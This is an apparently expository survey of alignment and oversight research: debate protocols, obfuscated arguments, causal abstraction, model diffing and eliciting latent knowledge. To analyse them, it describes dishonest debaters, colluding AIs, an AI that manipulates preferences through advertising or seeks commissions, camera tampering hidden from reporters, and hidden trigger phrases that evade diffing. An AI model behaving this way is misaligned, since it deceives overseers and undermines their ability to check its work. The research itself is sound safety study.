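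In the recursive form of debate, one AI states its answer and the ten smaller answers that support it. Its opponent picks one that it considers wrong, and the first AI has to defend that one in the same way. In a tree with ten levels, nine such choices lead to one small question, which a person can settle in a day. If an answer at any level is wrong, either it does not follow from its supporting answers, which the judge can see, or one of those answers is wrong and the opponent can pick it.

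This resembles an *interactive proof*, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it does not trust. For example, a colour-blind person can check a friend's claim that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The colour-blind person hides the balls, swaps them or leaves them alone at random, then shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped. A friend who could see no difference would have to guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so 20 correct answers make the colour-blind person confident that the claim is true.

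Irving and colleagues showed that, in theory, a debate between two perfect players lets a judge with limited time settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and any amount of time. If the judge instead reads a single written argument, they can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. But as *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) notes, the original proposal assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Real AIs don't have this, so an honest one could lose because the winning reply was too hard to find.

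### The guarantee of doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, want debate to be efficient in two ways. The honest debater should need little more computation than it would take to solve the problem alone, and the number of human judgements should not grow with the length of the solution. They prove that suitable protocols exist in several settings. In their example, an AI that drafts contracts could learn from feedback on a whole contract even though a person reads only a few sentences of it.

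In a simplified example, an AI has made 1,024 train bookings, and a manager wants to know how many were reasonable. The AI reports 1,000. An opponent with the same records correctly counts 990.

1. The opponent asks for separate counts for the first 512 bookings and the last 512. The two counts have to add up to 1,000, so at least one of them is too high.
2. The opponent picks a half whose count is too high and asks the AI to split it again.
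3. Ten halvings leave one booking, which the AI calls reasonable and the opponent does not.
4. The manager looks at that booking and decides who is right.

The manager makes one judgement instead of 1,024. The opponent needs only the assessments of each booking that it had already made to get its count. If the AI had counted correctly and answered every question truthfully, the opponent could not have reached a booking that the AI judged wrongly.

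The guarantee defines the right answer as the one that follows from the human judgements used to reach it. If misleading receipts would lead the manager to misjudge 50 of the 1,024 bookings, the debate establishes the count that the manager would have reached by examining every booking, including those 50 mistakes. The debate saves the manager time but doesn't improve the manager's judgement, so if the reference depends on wiser judgement than the manager's, a person with that judgement has to be the judge.

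People also give different answers to the same question on different days. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend their theorems to judgements that vary at random, and formalise the main theorem of this extension in Lean. The extension requires that small changes in the probabilities of the judgements have only a limited effect on the final answer. A question such as "were at least 1,000 bookings reasonable?" could break this condition if the true count is close to 1,000, because a slight change in how the manager judges borderline cases would reverse the answer.

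*How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026) aims for similar efficiency with a single AI and no opponent. It extends interactive proofs to computations that include human judgements, and does the same for a weaker kind of proof that is secure only against provers with limited computing power. Such protocols matter because debate fails if the opponent does not try to expose errors, for instance because the two AIs cooperate.

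### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In the booking example, the opponent could identify an inflated count because it had checked every booking. Researchers who tried recursive debate found that a dishonest AI could avoid being caught by building an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a mistake that neither side can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates this with Beth Barnes's example about prime numbers.

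A quick test can show that a thousand-digit product of two large primes is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest AI could claim that such a number is prime and support this by dividing the possible smaller factors into 1,000 ranges and claiming that no range contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without factoring the number. If it picks a range at random, it will miss the false claim 99.9% of the time.

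The judge has no good rule for such cases. If the judge accepts an argument unless someone finds a specific mistake, the dishonest AI nearly always wins. If the judge rejects an argument whenever the opponent insists it contains a mistake somewhere, honest AIs will lose with long arguments that are entirely correct.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by requiring the AI to lay out a computation that its opponent can repeat. But people often want help with questions for which nobody has such a computation, like whether a new drug will be safe or whether a proposed law will work as intended.

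### Estimating instead of pointing

In the 2025 protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, one AI, the prover, still splits the question into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, now gives each claim a probability of being true instead of having to name a false one. The prover then chooses a claim and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. Both sides can gain or lose points in every round.

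In the prime-number case, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%. These estimates imply that one claim is false on average, so the estimator does not have to accept that the number is prime. For 999 of the ranges, the estimate is too low by only 0.1 percentage points. It is badly wrong about the remaining range, but a prover that doesn't know which range this is cannot exploit the error. If the prover splits its chosen claim into another 1,000, the estimator's probabilities will be wrong by at most one in a million. The general proof relies on *computational indistinguishability*, which means nobody with the debaters' computing power can tell the estimates from the truth.

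The protocol therefore lets an honest estimator defeat an obfuscated argument without finding the flaw, using about as much computing power as its opponent. It also puts honest provers at a disadvantage. Suppose the number really is prime and an honest prover uses the same 1,000 claims. If the estimator gives each claim a 99.9% chance of being true, every estimate is nearly right, so the prover can gain very little by disputing any of them. But if the errors were independent, the estimates would imply only a 37% chance that all 1,000 claims are true.

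The theorem therefore assumes *stability*, meaning that the honest prover has an argument whose conclusion survives small errors in the estimates. An argument with ten necessary claims is much more stable than one with a thousand, since ten estimates of 99.9% imply a 99% chance that all ten claims are true. Mathematicians know of short proofs for prime numbers that an honest AI could use, but for most questions about what people would endorse on reflection, nobody knows whether a stable argument exists. Without one, the honest prover may lose even if its conclusion is true.

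Even where these theorems apply, they show only that a good strategy exists, and training might not find it. They also concern answers to questions, so to check whether an AI's action fits the reference, a person can ask two AIs to debate whether the reference would approve of it. The person does not need to have predicted the action. A verdict on one action does not show that the AI's whole policy is acceptable, but developers can use the verdicts as a training signal.

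### Experiments with human and AI judges

A common test gives the debaters information that the judge lacks. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had language models debate questions about a story that only the debaters could read. AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after a debate and 48% of the time without one. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%. The debaters could support their answers with quotations that a program had checked against the story. Such quotations greatly help the honest side, but often have no equivalent when people disagree about values.

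*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) was a harder test of debate because its judges already held mainstream or sceptical views. They assessed factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Some judges talked to two AI advisers who argued for opposite sides, and others to a single adviser. Debate improved accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points over the single adviser. The largest gain, 15.2 points, was for judges with mainstream views on COVID-19, while sceptical judges who had begun with the wrong answer gained 4.7. In a second study, AI judges told to adopt human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

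The results are less encouraging when the AI is much more capable than its overseer. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how language models of different strengths performed in four games between an overseer and the AI it supervises. It then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the AI were 400 Elo points stronger than the overseer. In chess, which uses the same kind of rating, a player with that advantage wins about ten games out of eleven. Even with models of intermediate strength helping to bridge the gap, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and only 10% for detecting deliberately hidden flaws in computer code.

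All three experiments used questions with known factual answers, because the researchers needed them to score the judges. A similar experiment on what people would endorse after reflection would need some independent record of what they actually endorsed after reflecting.

### How well models imitate people

An AI that consults a reflective human proxy needs a model of at least one person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions themselves, and again two weeks later.

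On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the simulated people matched the real people's answers about 69% of the time. The real people matched their own earlier answers only 81% of the time, so the researchers divided the first figure by the second and reported a normalised accuracy of 85%. Models given only a person's age, sex, race and political views reached a normalised accuracy of 71%, so the interviews added information. For economic games, in which people divide money or decide whether to trust a stranger, the researchers instead measured the correlation between the simulated and real people's behaviour. It was 0.66 after a similar adjustment for how consistently the real people behaved.

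A model can score well on this measure without predicting how people differ. If 80% of people answer yes to a question, a model that always answers yes is right 80% of the time. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) later ran 19 studies on both real people and "digital twins", which are language models given each person's answers to a large set of earlier questions. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was only about 0.2. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's. Detailed personal information helped the models predict how people differed, but did little to improve predictions of any one person's exact answer.

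However accurate they are, these models imitate stated answers. In Park's study, someone who gives the same thoughtless answer twice counts as highly predictable, and a model that reproduces that answer gets a full score. Testing a *reflective* proxy would require giving people evidence, time and opposing arguments, recording how their views changed, and checking whether the model had predicted the new views in advance. A successful test would cover days or weeks of reflection, but Yudkowsky's and Christiano's definitions extend much further, to a point where no real person could confirm the result.

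### A reference that conflicts, moves and responds

Even a perfect model of every living person might not yield a reference, because people's values conflict and change. Großmann separates three difficulties. The first is the normative one of deciding what the target should be. The second is finding out what people want and what an action will lead to. For example, an AI's work helping a drug company optimise how a protein binds may be harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar binding. The third is that the target changes over time, as social attitudes to gender and sexuality have within a few decades.

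The AI can also cause the change. Großmann calls this *performative target shift*, and suggests that people who talk to AI systems every day may gradually become more willing to let them act independently. The booking AI always books the fast train, which the traveller scores at 5 for a holiday, against 7 for the cheap one, so its regret is 2. Suppose it shows the traveller advertisements for fast trains until the traveller scores them at 8. Its regret by the new scores is 0, although its bookings have not changed. Testing the AI against the old scores would expose this, but it would also penalise an AI that correctly responded to a new preference, such as a preference for fast trains that the traveller developed because of a bad back.

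*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that three philosophical problems together prevent any formal statement of values from keeping AI systems aligned as they become more capable.

The first is David Hume's observation that facts alone do not entail what ought to happen. A record of someone choosing A over B may reflect a deep commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding, and more records of the same kind will not show which choices deserve respect. The second is Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no single scoring function can represent them all. The third is that AI changes the world its values were written for. Developers might train an AI to be "transparent" when that only means explaining itself clearly. If the AI later becomes able to give clear explanations that do not match its internal workings, "transparent" could mean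 either clear or accurate, and the original training does not determine which.

According to Spizzirri, each solution depends on the others. Learning values from data requires the data to converge, which they may not do if values are plural. Weighting those values requires a reason for the weights, which data cannot supply. Both require concepts that keep their meaning.

Idealisation partly answers the first and third problems. Its defenders openly assume that an AI ought to follow what people would endorse on reflection, and do not claim to derive this from facts alone. A critic can still reject the assumption. Yudkowsky's extrapolated people also do not have to keep using today's concepts. They could learn that "transparent" has come to cover two different things and say which one they had wanted.

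Spizzirri's argument about *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about how to resolve conflicts between values, is harder to answer. Meta-preferences are values too, so people can disagree about them in the same way. Yudkowsky wants people's wishes extrapolated as they themselves would wish, which is a meta-preference. If one person wants to be guided by a calmer version of themselves and another by a more passionate one, there may be no neutral way to choose between the two methods. The order in which someone meets new arguments could also affect where they end up. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different end points, each the best by its own standard, and is content with that provided the result is a good place to live. This means that "what humanity would want" may not be a single reference.

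### Fair procedures and partial agreement

Großmann discusses one reply, by Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, who accept that people's values differ and propose aligning AI with principles chosen through a fair process. This may secure agreement where a list of values would not, just as people who disagree about a law can still accept the result of an election. Großmann finds this proposal more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that it replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process.

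Much can depend on that definition. Suppose the voters in a small election have reflected as much as anyone could ask and still rank three policies for an AI differently.

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 35% | C | B | A |
| 25% | B | C | A |

If the policy with the most first choices wins, the AI should follow A. If B is eliminated for having the fewest first choices and its supporters' votes go to their second choice, C beats A by 60% to 40%. If people compare the policies in pairs, B beats A by 60% to 40% and C by 65% to 35%. Each procedure is arguably fair, but each produces a different reference.

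The second reply is to use only what people agree on. Suppose everybody ranks a fourth policy, D, last. All three procedures reject it, so a developer doesn't have to decide which procedure is best before forbidding the AI to follow D. This is close to Yudkowsky's original rule that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. It also weakens the argument from plural values, because a reference can rule out some options without ranking every pair.

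Spizzirri replies that an AI still has to do something when several options remain, and that picking one arbitrarily gives up the claim to follow human values. This seems too strict for a single decision, since an AI that chooses either of two acceptable options has done nothing the reference forbids. The objection has more force over many decisions, because an AI that always resolved such cases in favour of safety over freedom would in effect give safety more weight, even if each choice was acceptable on its own. To detect this, the reference would have to include standards for patterns of choices as well as single ones.

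When reflection could lead to several sets of values, a developer can also ask the AI to choose an option with low regret under every set. Suppose a traveller might end up caring mainly about time, scoring a fast ticket at 2 and a cheap one at 1, or mainly about money, with the scores reversed. Booking either ticket risks a regret of 1. If the traveller would score an exchangeable ticket at 1.8 either way, booking that one limits the regret to 0.2. Yudkowsky similarly wants the AI to leave options open where humanity's future wishes are unpredictable.

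Keeping options open is not always possible, because some decisions cannot wait. Doing nothing may also harm the people who most need a change. Policies that everyone agrees on may exclude most of the improvements that people want from a powerful AI. For example, a rule that required near-universal agreement in 1800 would have left slavery in place.

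## Comparing internal workings with the reference

Regret tests and debates evaluate an AI by its choices, so an AI that agrees with its reference by coincidence can pass them. On a stricter view, an AI tracks its reference only if what the reference specifies causes its choices. Evidence for this causal link has to come from inside the network.

Suppose a traveller tests two booking AIs on 1,000 trips, each for a meeting or a holiday. All the meetings are on weekdays, when the railway pays a commission on fast trains, and all the holidays begin at weekends, when it pays none. One AI books the fast train if the trip is for a meeting, and the other books it if there is a commission. They make the same 1,000 bookings, and will differ only when a meeting falls at a weekend or a holiday begins on a weekday.

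Finding a trip's purpose recorded inside the network does not show that the AI uses it to choose a booking. The commission-seeking AI may also record that a trip is for a meeting, perhaps because it adds the trip to a calendar. To test whether the record affects the booking, the traveller can ask each AI to book a holiday and overwrite its internal record of the trip's purpose with "meeting". The AI that books by purpose switches to the fast train, and the commission-seeking AI does not.

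A tester who thought of trying such trips could have told these two apart from outside, but some systems differ only internally. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes two circuits that give the same output for every input. Both receive two pairs of symbols and report whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the symbols match in both pairs or in neither. The stepwise circuit checks each pair and compares the two results. The one-step circuit computes the answer directly from the four symbols. It also checks the first pair, but never uses the result. Replacing that result with its opposite always reverses the stepwise circuit's answer and never changes the one-step circuit's.

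The difference matters when the task changes. Someone who solves the puzzle stepwise with shapes and faces needs to learn only how to tell whether two arrows match in order to solve it with arrows. We have no similar reason to expect the one-step method to work with arrows.

### Causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* turns this kind of overwriting into a general test. It is a mapping under which changes inside a network have the effects that a simpler algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the general theory for neural networks, and Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, use a simple version:

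1. Choose a reference algorithm that is simple enough to write down, with a variable for each intermediate result.
2. Map each variable to a part of the network, such as a group of neurons.
3. Pick two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. Run the network on the source and record the values in the part mapped to one variable.
4. Run the network on the base, but replace the values in that part with the recorded ones.
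5. Make the same replacement in the algorithm, and check whether the two outputs agree.

Researchers call the replacement an *interchange intervention*. If a variable V is mapped to neurons H and there are n possible inputs, the *interchange intervention accuracy* is

(1/n²) Σ [N(b, H ← H(s)) = A(b, V ← V(s))],

where the sum covers every base b and source s, N is the network's output after the swap, and A is the algorithm's. The square bracket counts as 1 if the outputs are equal and 0 if not. The accuracy is therefore the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. With many possible inputs, researchers estimate it from a sample of pairs.

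Geiger, Wu and colleagues give an example with two neurons. To put their numbers in terms of train bookings, suppose the AI should book the fast train only if the trip is for a meeting *and* the fare is within budget. The reference algorithm has one variable for each condition. If m is 1 for a meeting and b is 1 for a fare within budget, the network computes

h₁ = 0.45m + 0.05b and h₂ = 0.05m + 0.5b,

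and books the fast train if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.

| Trip | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting, within budget | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | Fast |
| Meeting, over budget | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | Cheap |
| Holiday, within budget | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | Cheap |
| Holiday, over budget | 0 | 0 | 0 | Cheap |

All four bookings are right. We map "meeting" to h₁ and "within budget" to h₂. We then take the holiday within budget as the base and the meeting over budget as the source, and copy h₁ from the source to the base. The algorithm then has a meeting within budget, so it books the fast train. The network has 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95, so it books the cheap train.

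Swapping each of the two neurons for all 16 ordered pairs of trips gives 32 swaps. The network's output differs from the algorithm's on six of them, so its accuracy is 81.25%. These mismatches occur because each neuron also responds slightly to the other condition, and the sum passes 1 only when both small contributions are present.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues then trained the network on one of the failed swaps. A single update raised the accuracy to 100% without changing any of the four outputs. Developers can therefore use a reference algorithm to shape a network's workings as well as to check them. On three larger tasks (reading handwritten digits, following instructions on a grid and comparing the meanings of sentences), the same training gave better results than the alternatives the researchers tried.

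Most trained networks spread a variable across several neurons that also carry other variables. For example, one neuron might hold x + y and another x − y, so that x is their average. *Distributed alignment search*, the method of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), looks for such combinations of neurons. It learns a rotation of a layer's values, which amounts to choosing new axes, and makes the swaps along those axes instead of neuron by neuron. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied this approach to Alpaca, a language model. One task was to judge whether a price lies between two amounts, which an algorithm can do by comparing the price with each amount and combining the results.

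### Matching any network to any algorithm

A rotation is a very limited kind of mapping, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital pictures can.
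- Different inputs always produce different internal states, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some internal state that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network gives the right outputs for the task.

The second and third assumptions suggest how a perfect match can arise. If every input produces a distinct internal state, a complex enough mapping can identify the input from the state and compute the algorithm's variables from it. After a swap, the mapping can select an internal state that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. Because the mapping is then performing the algorithm's computation, the match is no evidence of how the network reaches its answers. On the 1,000 test trips, an unrestricted mapping could match the commission-seeking AI to an algorithm that uses only the trip's purpose.

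Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find such mappings. They used reversible neural networks as mappings and applied them to untrained models, whose weights were still random. In one experiment, the task was a version of the two-pairs puzzle. The most complex mappings matched a small untrained network to the stepwise algorithm on more than 80% of swaps, compared with about 50% for guessing.

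The other main experiment used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models read about two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and had to complete a sentence such as "Kristi gave it to" with the other name. The reference algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a complex mapping, untrained models of every size reached 100% accuracy. The theorem does not cover untrained models, because they do not solve the task, so the problem occurs in more cases than the theorem proves.

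The researchers had trouble matching an algorithm that stores a copy of the first symbol to solve the two-pairs puzzle. Its match rate stayed near 50% with every kind of mapping. A mapping trained on only 1,000 examples matched those examples more than 99% of the time, so the researchers suspect that their mappings were too small to learn the general rule.

They call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. A test that allows only linear mappings, such as rotations, may miss variables that a network stores in a more complicated form, but allowing every mapping makes the test worthless, and researchers have not agreed on a limit in between. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that small recurrent networks store sequences in a non-linear form, though they knew of no non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

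### Limits on the mapping and tests on new inputs

One reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as linear ones. In the Pythia experiment, linear mappings did not match the untrained 410-million-parameter model well. Their accuracy rose during training, roughly in step with the model's own performance, as expected if they were detecting something the model had learned. But linear mappings sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so they too may compute part of the answer.

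*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) goes further by fixing the mapping in advance. It simplifies a network by replacing some of its mechanisms, and the mapping only keeps the values that remain. The mapping is not trained, so it cannot learn to solve the task. However, this method compares the network with a reduced version of itself, so people still have to check whether that version works as their own reference requires.

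Another reply is to test the mapping on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained the mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, the match with the untrained model disappeared. The trained model still matched perfectly with a complex mapping and fairly well with a linear one. This is strong evidence that the perfect scores for untrained models depended on familiar names. Testing on new names is also a practical safeguard, although a mapping that passes may still fail on less similar inputs.

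Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion from it. In their view, a network that matches an algorithm under some complicated mapping does implement that algorithm in a minimal sense, because the mapping shows how to control the network. They deny that every such match *explains* the network's behaviour, because a good explanation must also predict what the network will do with untested inputs, and a contrived mapping helps little with that.

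Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether simple mappings help. They first located an algorithm's variables in language models using familiar inputs. Then they changed the inputs in ways that should not matter, such as giving prices in lira instead of dollars, and tried to predict which answers would be right. Their best method takes the variable's value from the new input and inserts it into many examples the model has already solved. If the outputs change as the algorithm predicts, the model is probably still using the same algorithm, and its answer is probably right.

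Across five tasks, methods based on causal variables beat both the model's own confidence and other internal signals on the changed inputs. The best method raised the average probability of ranking a right answer above a wrong one by 13.84%. This is close to what a verifier wants, which is a reason to trust an answer without working it out independently. However, the method gives only a statistical prediction and requires a known algorithm for the task.

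Interchange intervention accuracy can miss invalid explanations. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tests it on pairs of valid and invalid explanations of fully understood systems, including a simulated gas, a computer chip and a small transformer. In six experiments with deliberately subtle errors, it detected only two of the six invalid explanations. The paper's own measure, the *causal abstraction error*, detected all six.

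The usual measure compares only final outputs and never disturbs the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. The new measure also puts random values into those parts. Suppose an explanation of a booking AI mentions only the purpose of the trip. If the rest of the network contains a record of the commission that can change the booking, the error rises under the new measure.

About 30 swaps were enough to expose most of the invalid explanations, but rarer errors take more. An explanation that fails on one input in a million would take about three million random swaps to expose with 95% probability, so looking inside a network does not by itself solve the problem of rare failures. Méloux and colleagues also concede that a sufficiently contrived mapping can still pass.

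Even a sound match between a network and an algorithm may not be the only one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that several mappings can link the same network to the same algorithm, and Sutter and colleagues cite earlier work in which several algorithms fit the same network. A tester who suspects that a booking AI is seeking commissions should therefore also test a commission-seeking algorithm, using mappings of the same complexity, and see whether it or the reference algorithm predicts the AI's behaviour on new trips.

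### Model diffing

Causal abstraction needs a reference that someone can write as an algorithm. People can do this for comparing prices, but not for everything a thoughtful person would consider before making a hard decision. They may still have an earlier model they trust, which can serve as the reference instead. *Model diffing* compares a model with its predecessor to find *features* that differ. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that represents something, such as a topic or a tone of voice. These differences can suggest what has changed in how the model works, which the proofs about outputs described earlier cannot do.

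A common tool is the *crosscoder*, a small network trained to reconstruct both models' internal activity on the same text from a shared list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and each has a separate pattern in each model. If a feature's pattern is strong in the new model and almost absent from the old one, further training may have added it. Researchers read the texts that activate the feature most, then *steer* the model by adding the pattern to its activity and check whether its behaviour changes as expected.

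Narrow training can change a model's behaviour while leaving most of its features unchanged, which makes the relevant ones easy to miss. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves part of the list for features the two models don't share, and passes the difference between the models' activity through that part. The paper tested this on ten models that had received narrow extra training, which in some had caused much broader misbehaviour. The new method found a relevant feature in all ten models, and three earlier versions did so in six, five and four of them. The last two versions differed only in how many features could be active at once, and the one that allowed more did worse.

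A model counted as a success if the method found a feature that explained the known change and passed the steering check. In a real audit, nobody knows how many changes there are, so finding one does not show that there are no others. Also, even if the ten models were a random sample, ten successes would be compatible with a method that fails on a quarter of models.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the comparison to models with different designs, so the reference doesn't have to be a predecessor. One of its pairs was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The crosscoder was trained on 100 million matched pairs of internal states from the two models' middle layers, using web text and chat conversations. A crosscoder cannot learn a feature that is never active in its training text, so it would probably miss one that responds only to a secret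 phrase. Diffing also reveals only differences, so if the older model already chose trains for the commission, the newer one could do the same without any new feature appearing.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Overseers can also ask the AI, which may have information about its actions that they lack. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu gave the name *eliciting latent knowledge* to the problem of getting an AI to report such information.

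LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* quotes an example in which developers train a model to predict what cameras will show, then search for actions that lead to footage people like. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, so the footage looks good whatever is happening. The footage does not show the tampering, but the model may represent it internally because this helps it predict the footage.

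The developers could train a *reporter*, a component that answers questions using the model's internal state. They want a *direct translator*, which reports what the model represents, but they may get a *human simulator*, which reports what a person would infer from limited evidence (*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, 2026).

| Situation | What a person would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
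|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering | No tampering | No tampering | No tampering |
| Obvious tampering | Tampering | Tampering | Tampering |
| Hidden tampering | No tampering | Tampering | No tampering |

The two reporters give different answers only when tampering is hidden, and people cannot label those cases correctly. If the training examples come only from the other two situations, both reporters score perfectly. Adding examples of hidden tampering would instead favor the human simulator, because people would label them "no tampering".

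*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a *truthful* answer, which is correct, from an *honest* one, which reports whatever the AI considers most probable. The two coincide when the AI is capable enough and has enough information, so developers might hope to produce honesty by rewarding correct answers.

Two of their theorems limit that hope. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every AI that performs optimally in all conditions will reproduce the evaluator's judgements instead of answering honestly. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training that treats all equally successful AIs alike may still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

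Suppose an engineer correctly labels 10,000 pieces of code as sound or faulty, and an AI learns to predict the labels perfectly. In use, 1% of the code contains a subtle fault that the engineer would miss. An honest AI that can detect these faults reports them, but an AI that simulates the engineer calls the faulty code sound, even though both predicted every training label correctly.

The paper's impossibility result is narrower than its title suggests. The theorem for a perfect training record shows that such training may, but need not, produce a simulator. It does not cover training that reliably favours honest reporters for some other reason, such as their simplicity, though developers would need evidence that the training does so. It also does not rule out feedback based on the AI's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues recommend researching. They assume that people and the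 AI divide the world into the same variables. If that assumption is false, it may be unclear what an honest answer would be.

In a talk abstract posted by the host, Gerlach, Christiano argues that eliciting a model's knowledge in only the easy cases would go much of the way towards deploying powerful AI safely. In such cases it is fairly clear which facts the model has learned, and people can easily put them into words.

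*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it to answer as if the evaluator were ideal. The model might then use knowledge that no real evaluator could check, or it might imitate an evaluator slightly better than any it was trained under. Feedback on its answers alone would not show which had happened. The paper cites earlier work that found truth-related directions in a model's internal activity without using labels. Such directions are evidence that the information is present, but not that the model's answers depend on it.

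To test that dependence, researchers could record the internal values that represent tampering in an obvious case and insert them into a case without tampering, while keeping the predicted footage the same. A direct translator's answer should change, but a human simulator's should not. However, researchers have to locate those values using cases of tampering that people noticed, so they may instead find the model's representation of what people notice. A more flexible mapping would not solve this, because researchers might find a "tampering" variable with it even in an untrained network.

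## Whether a learned system has choices that can be related to a reference

An AI can report its beliefs honestly only if it has beliefs, and can share a traveller's values only if it has values. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the program. Nobody writes a goal into a trained network this way, and training does not necessarily produce stable beliefs or values.

### Which definitions need beliefs and values

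| Relation | What the AI must have | What the reference must have |
|---|---|---|
| Similar outputs | Outputs | Outputs |
| Limited departure from a trusted policy | Probabilities for its actions | Probabilities for the same actions |
| Low regret | A policy | A reward function |
| Similar reward functions | A reward function that it acts on | A reward function |
| Justified delegation | A policy, and for total trust also expectations | Beliefs and values |
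| Trust in its own successors | Beliefs and values | The AI's own earlier values |
| Endorsement by an idealised human | Actions that the human can judge | Values that settle after reflection |
| Matching internal workings | Internal parts that affect its outputs | An algorithm or an earlier model |
| Honest reporting | Beliefs | None |

Measuring a system's regret uses only the reference's scores, so even a thermostat has a regret according to the scores of the people in the room. Only tests that question an agent about its own reward function require the agent to act rationally on that function.

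Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume even less. Their method for estimating how often a system violates people's requirements works for any network, regardless of its training or internal computation. The method also ignores the cause of a violation. If an AI writes code that passes every supplied test but contains a bug on an untested input, that counts as a violation whether the AI exploited the tests or failed to generalise.

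People attribute values to one another largely to predict behaviour they haven't seen. Someone who knows that a traveller cares about time can guess which ferry the traveller would take, even after watching them book only trains. If a network has no stable values, people may have no similar way to predict its behaviour in cases they haven't checked. A bound on outputs covers only its stated region, and a test covers only the kinds of situation it samples.

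### Separating values from mistakes

Every policy is optimal for at least one reward function, the one that assigns zero to everything. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, if an agent can make mistakes, choosing the simplest explanation of its behaviour is not enough to rule out such trivial answers.

They split an explanation into two parts. The reward function R describes what the agent wants. The *planner* p turns any reward function into a policy, and includes all the agent's errors and biases. The pair fits an observed policy π if

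p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about inferring people's preferences from their behaviour, but the mathematics applies to any policy, including an AI's. The booking AI always chooses the fast train, although the traveller would prefer the cheap one for holidays. Here are five explanations of the AI's bookings, each with what the AI would do if developers made its reasoning perfect without changing its values.

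| What the AI wants | How it reasons | What it would book with perfect reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What the traveller wants | Correctly about meetings, but books holidays out of habit | Fast for meetings, cheap for holidays |
| Fast trains | Perfectly | Always fast |
| Cheap trains | Always picks what it wants least | Always cheap |
| Nothing | Books the fast train whatever it wants | Either |
| The opposite of what the traveller wants | Picks what it wants least for meetings, and books holidays out of habit | Cheap for meetings, fast for holidays |

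All five explanations fit every booking, and more observations of the same policy would not distinguish between them. The differences matter when the AI improves. A developer who believed the first explanation would expect better reasoning to fix the holiday bookings. If the last explanation were true, better reasoning would lead the AI to make the worse booking on every trip.

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Applying a planner to a reward function produces the policy and takes only a short extra instruction, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three explanations in the middle of the table consist of the policy plus a few lines of code, so they are about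 as simple as an explanation can be. The last differs from the first only by two minus signs, one on the reward function and one inside the planner, so simplicity cannot distinguish a set of values from its exact opposite.

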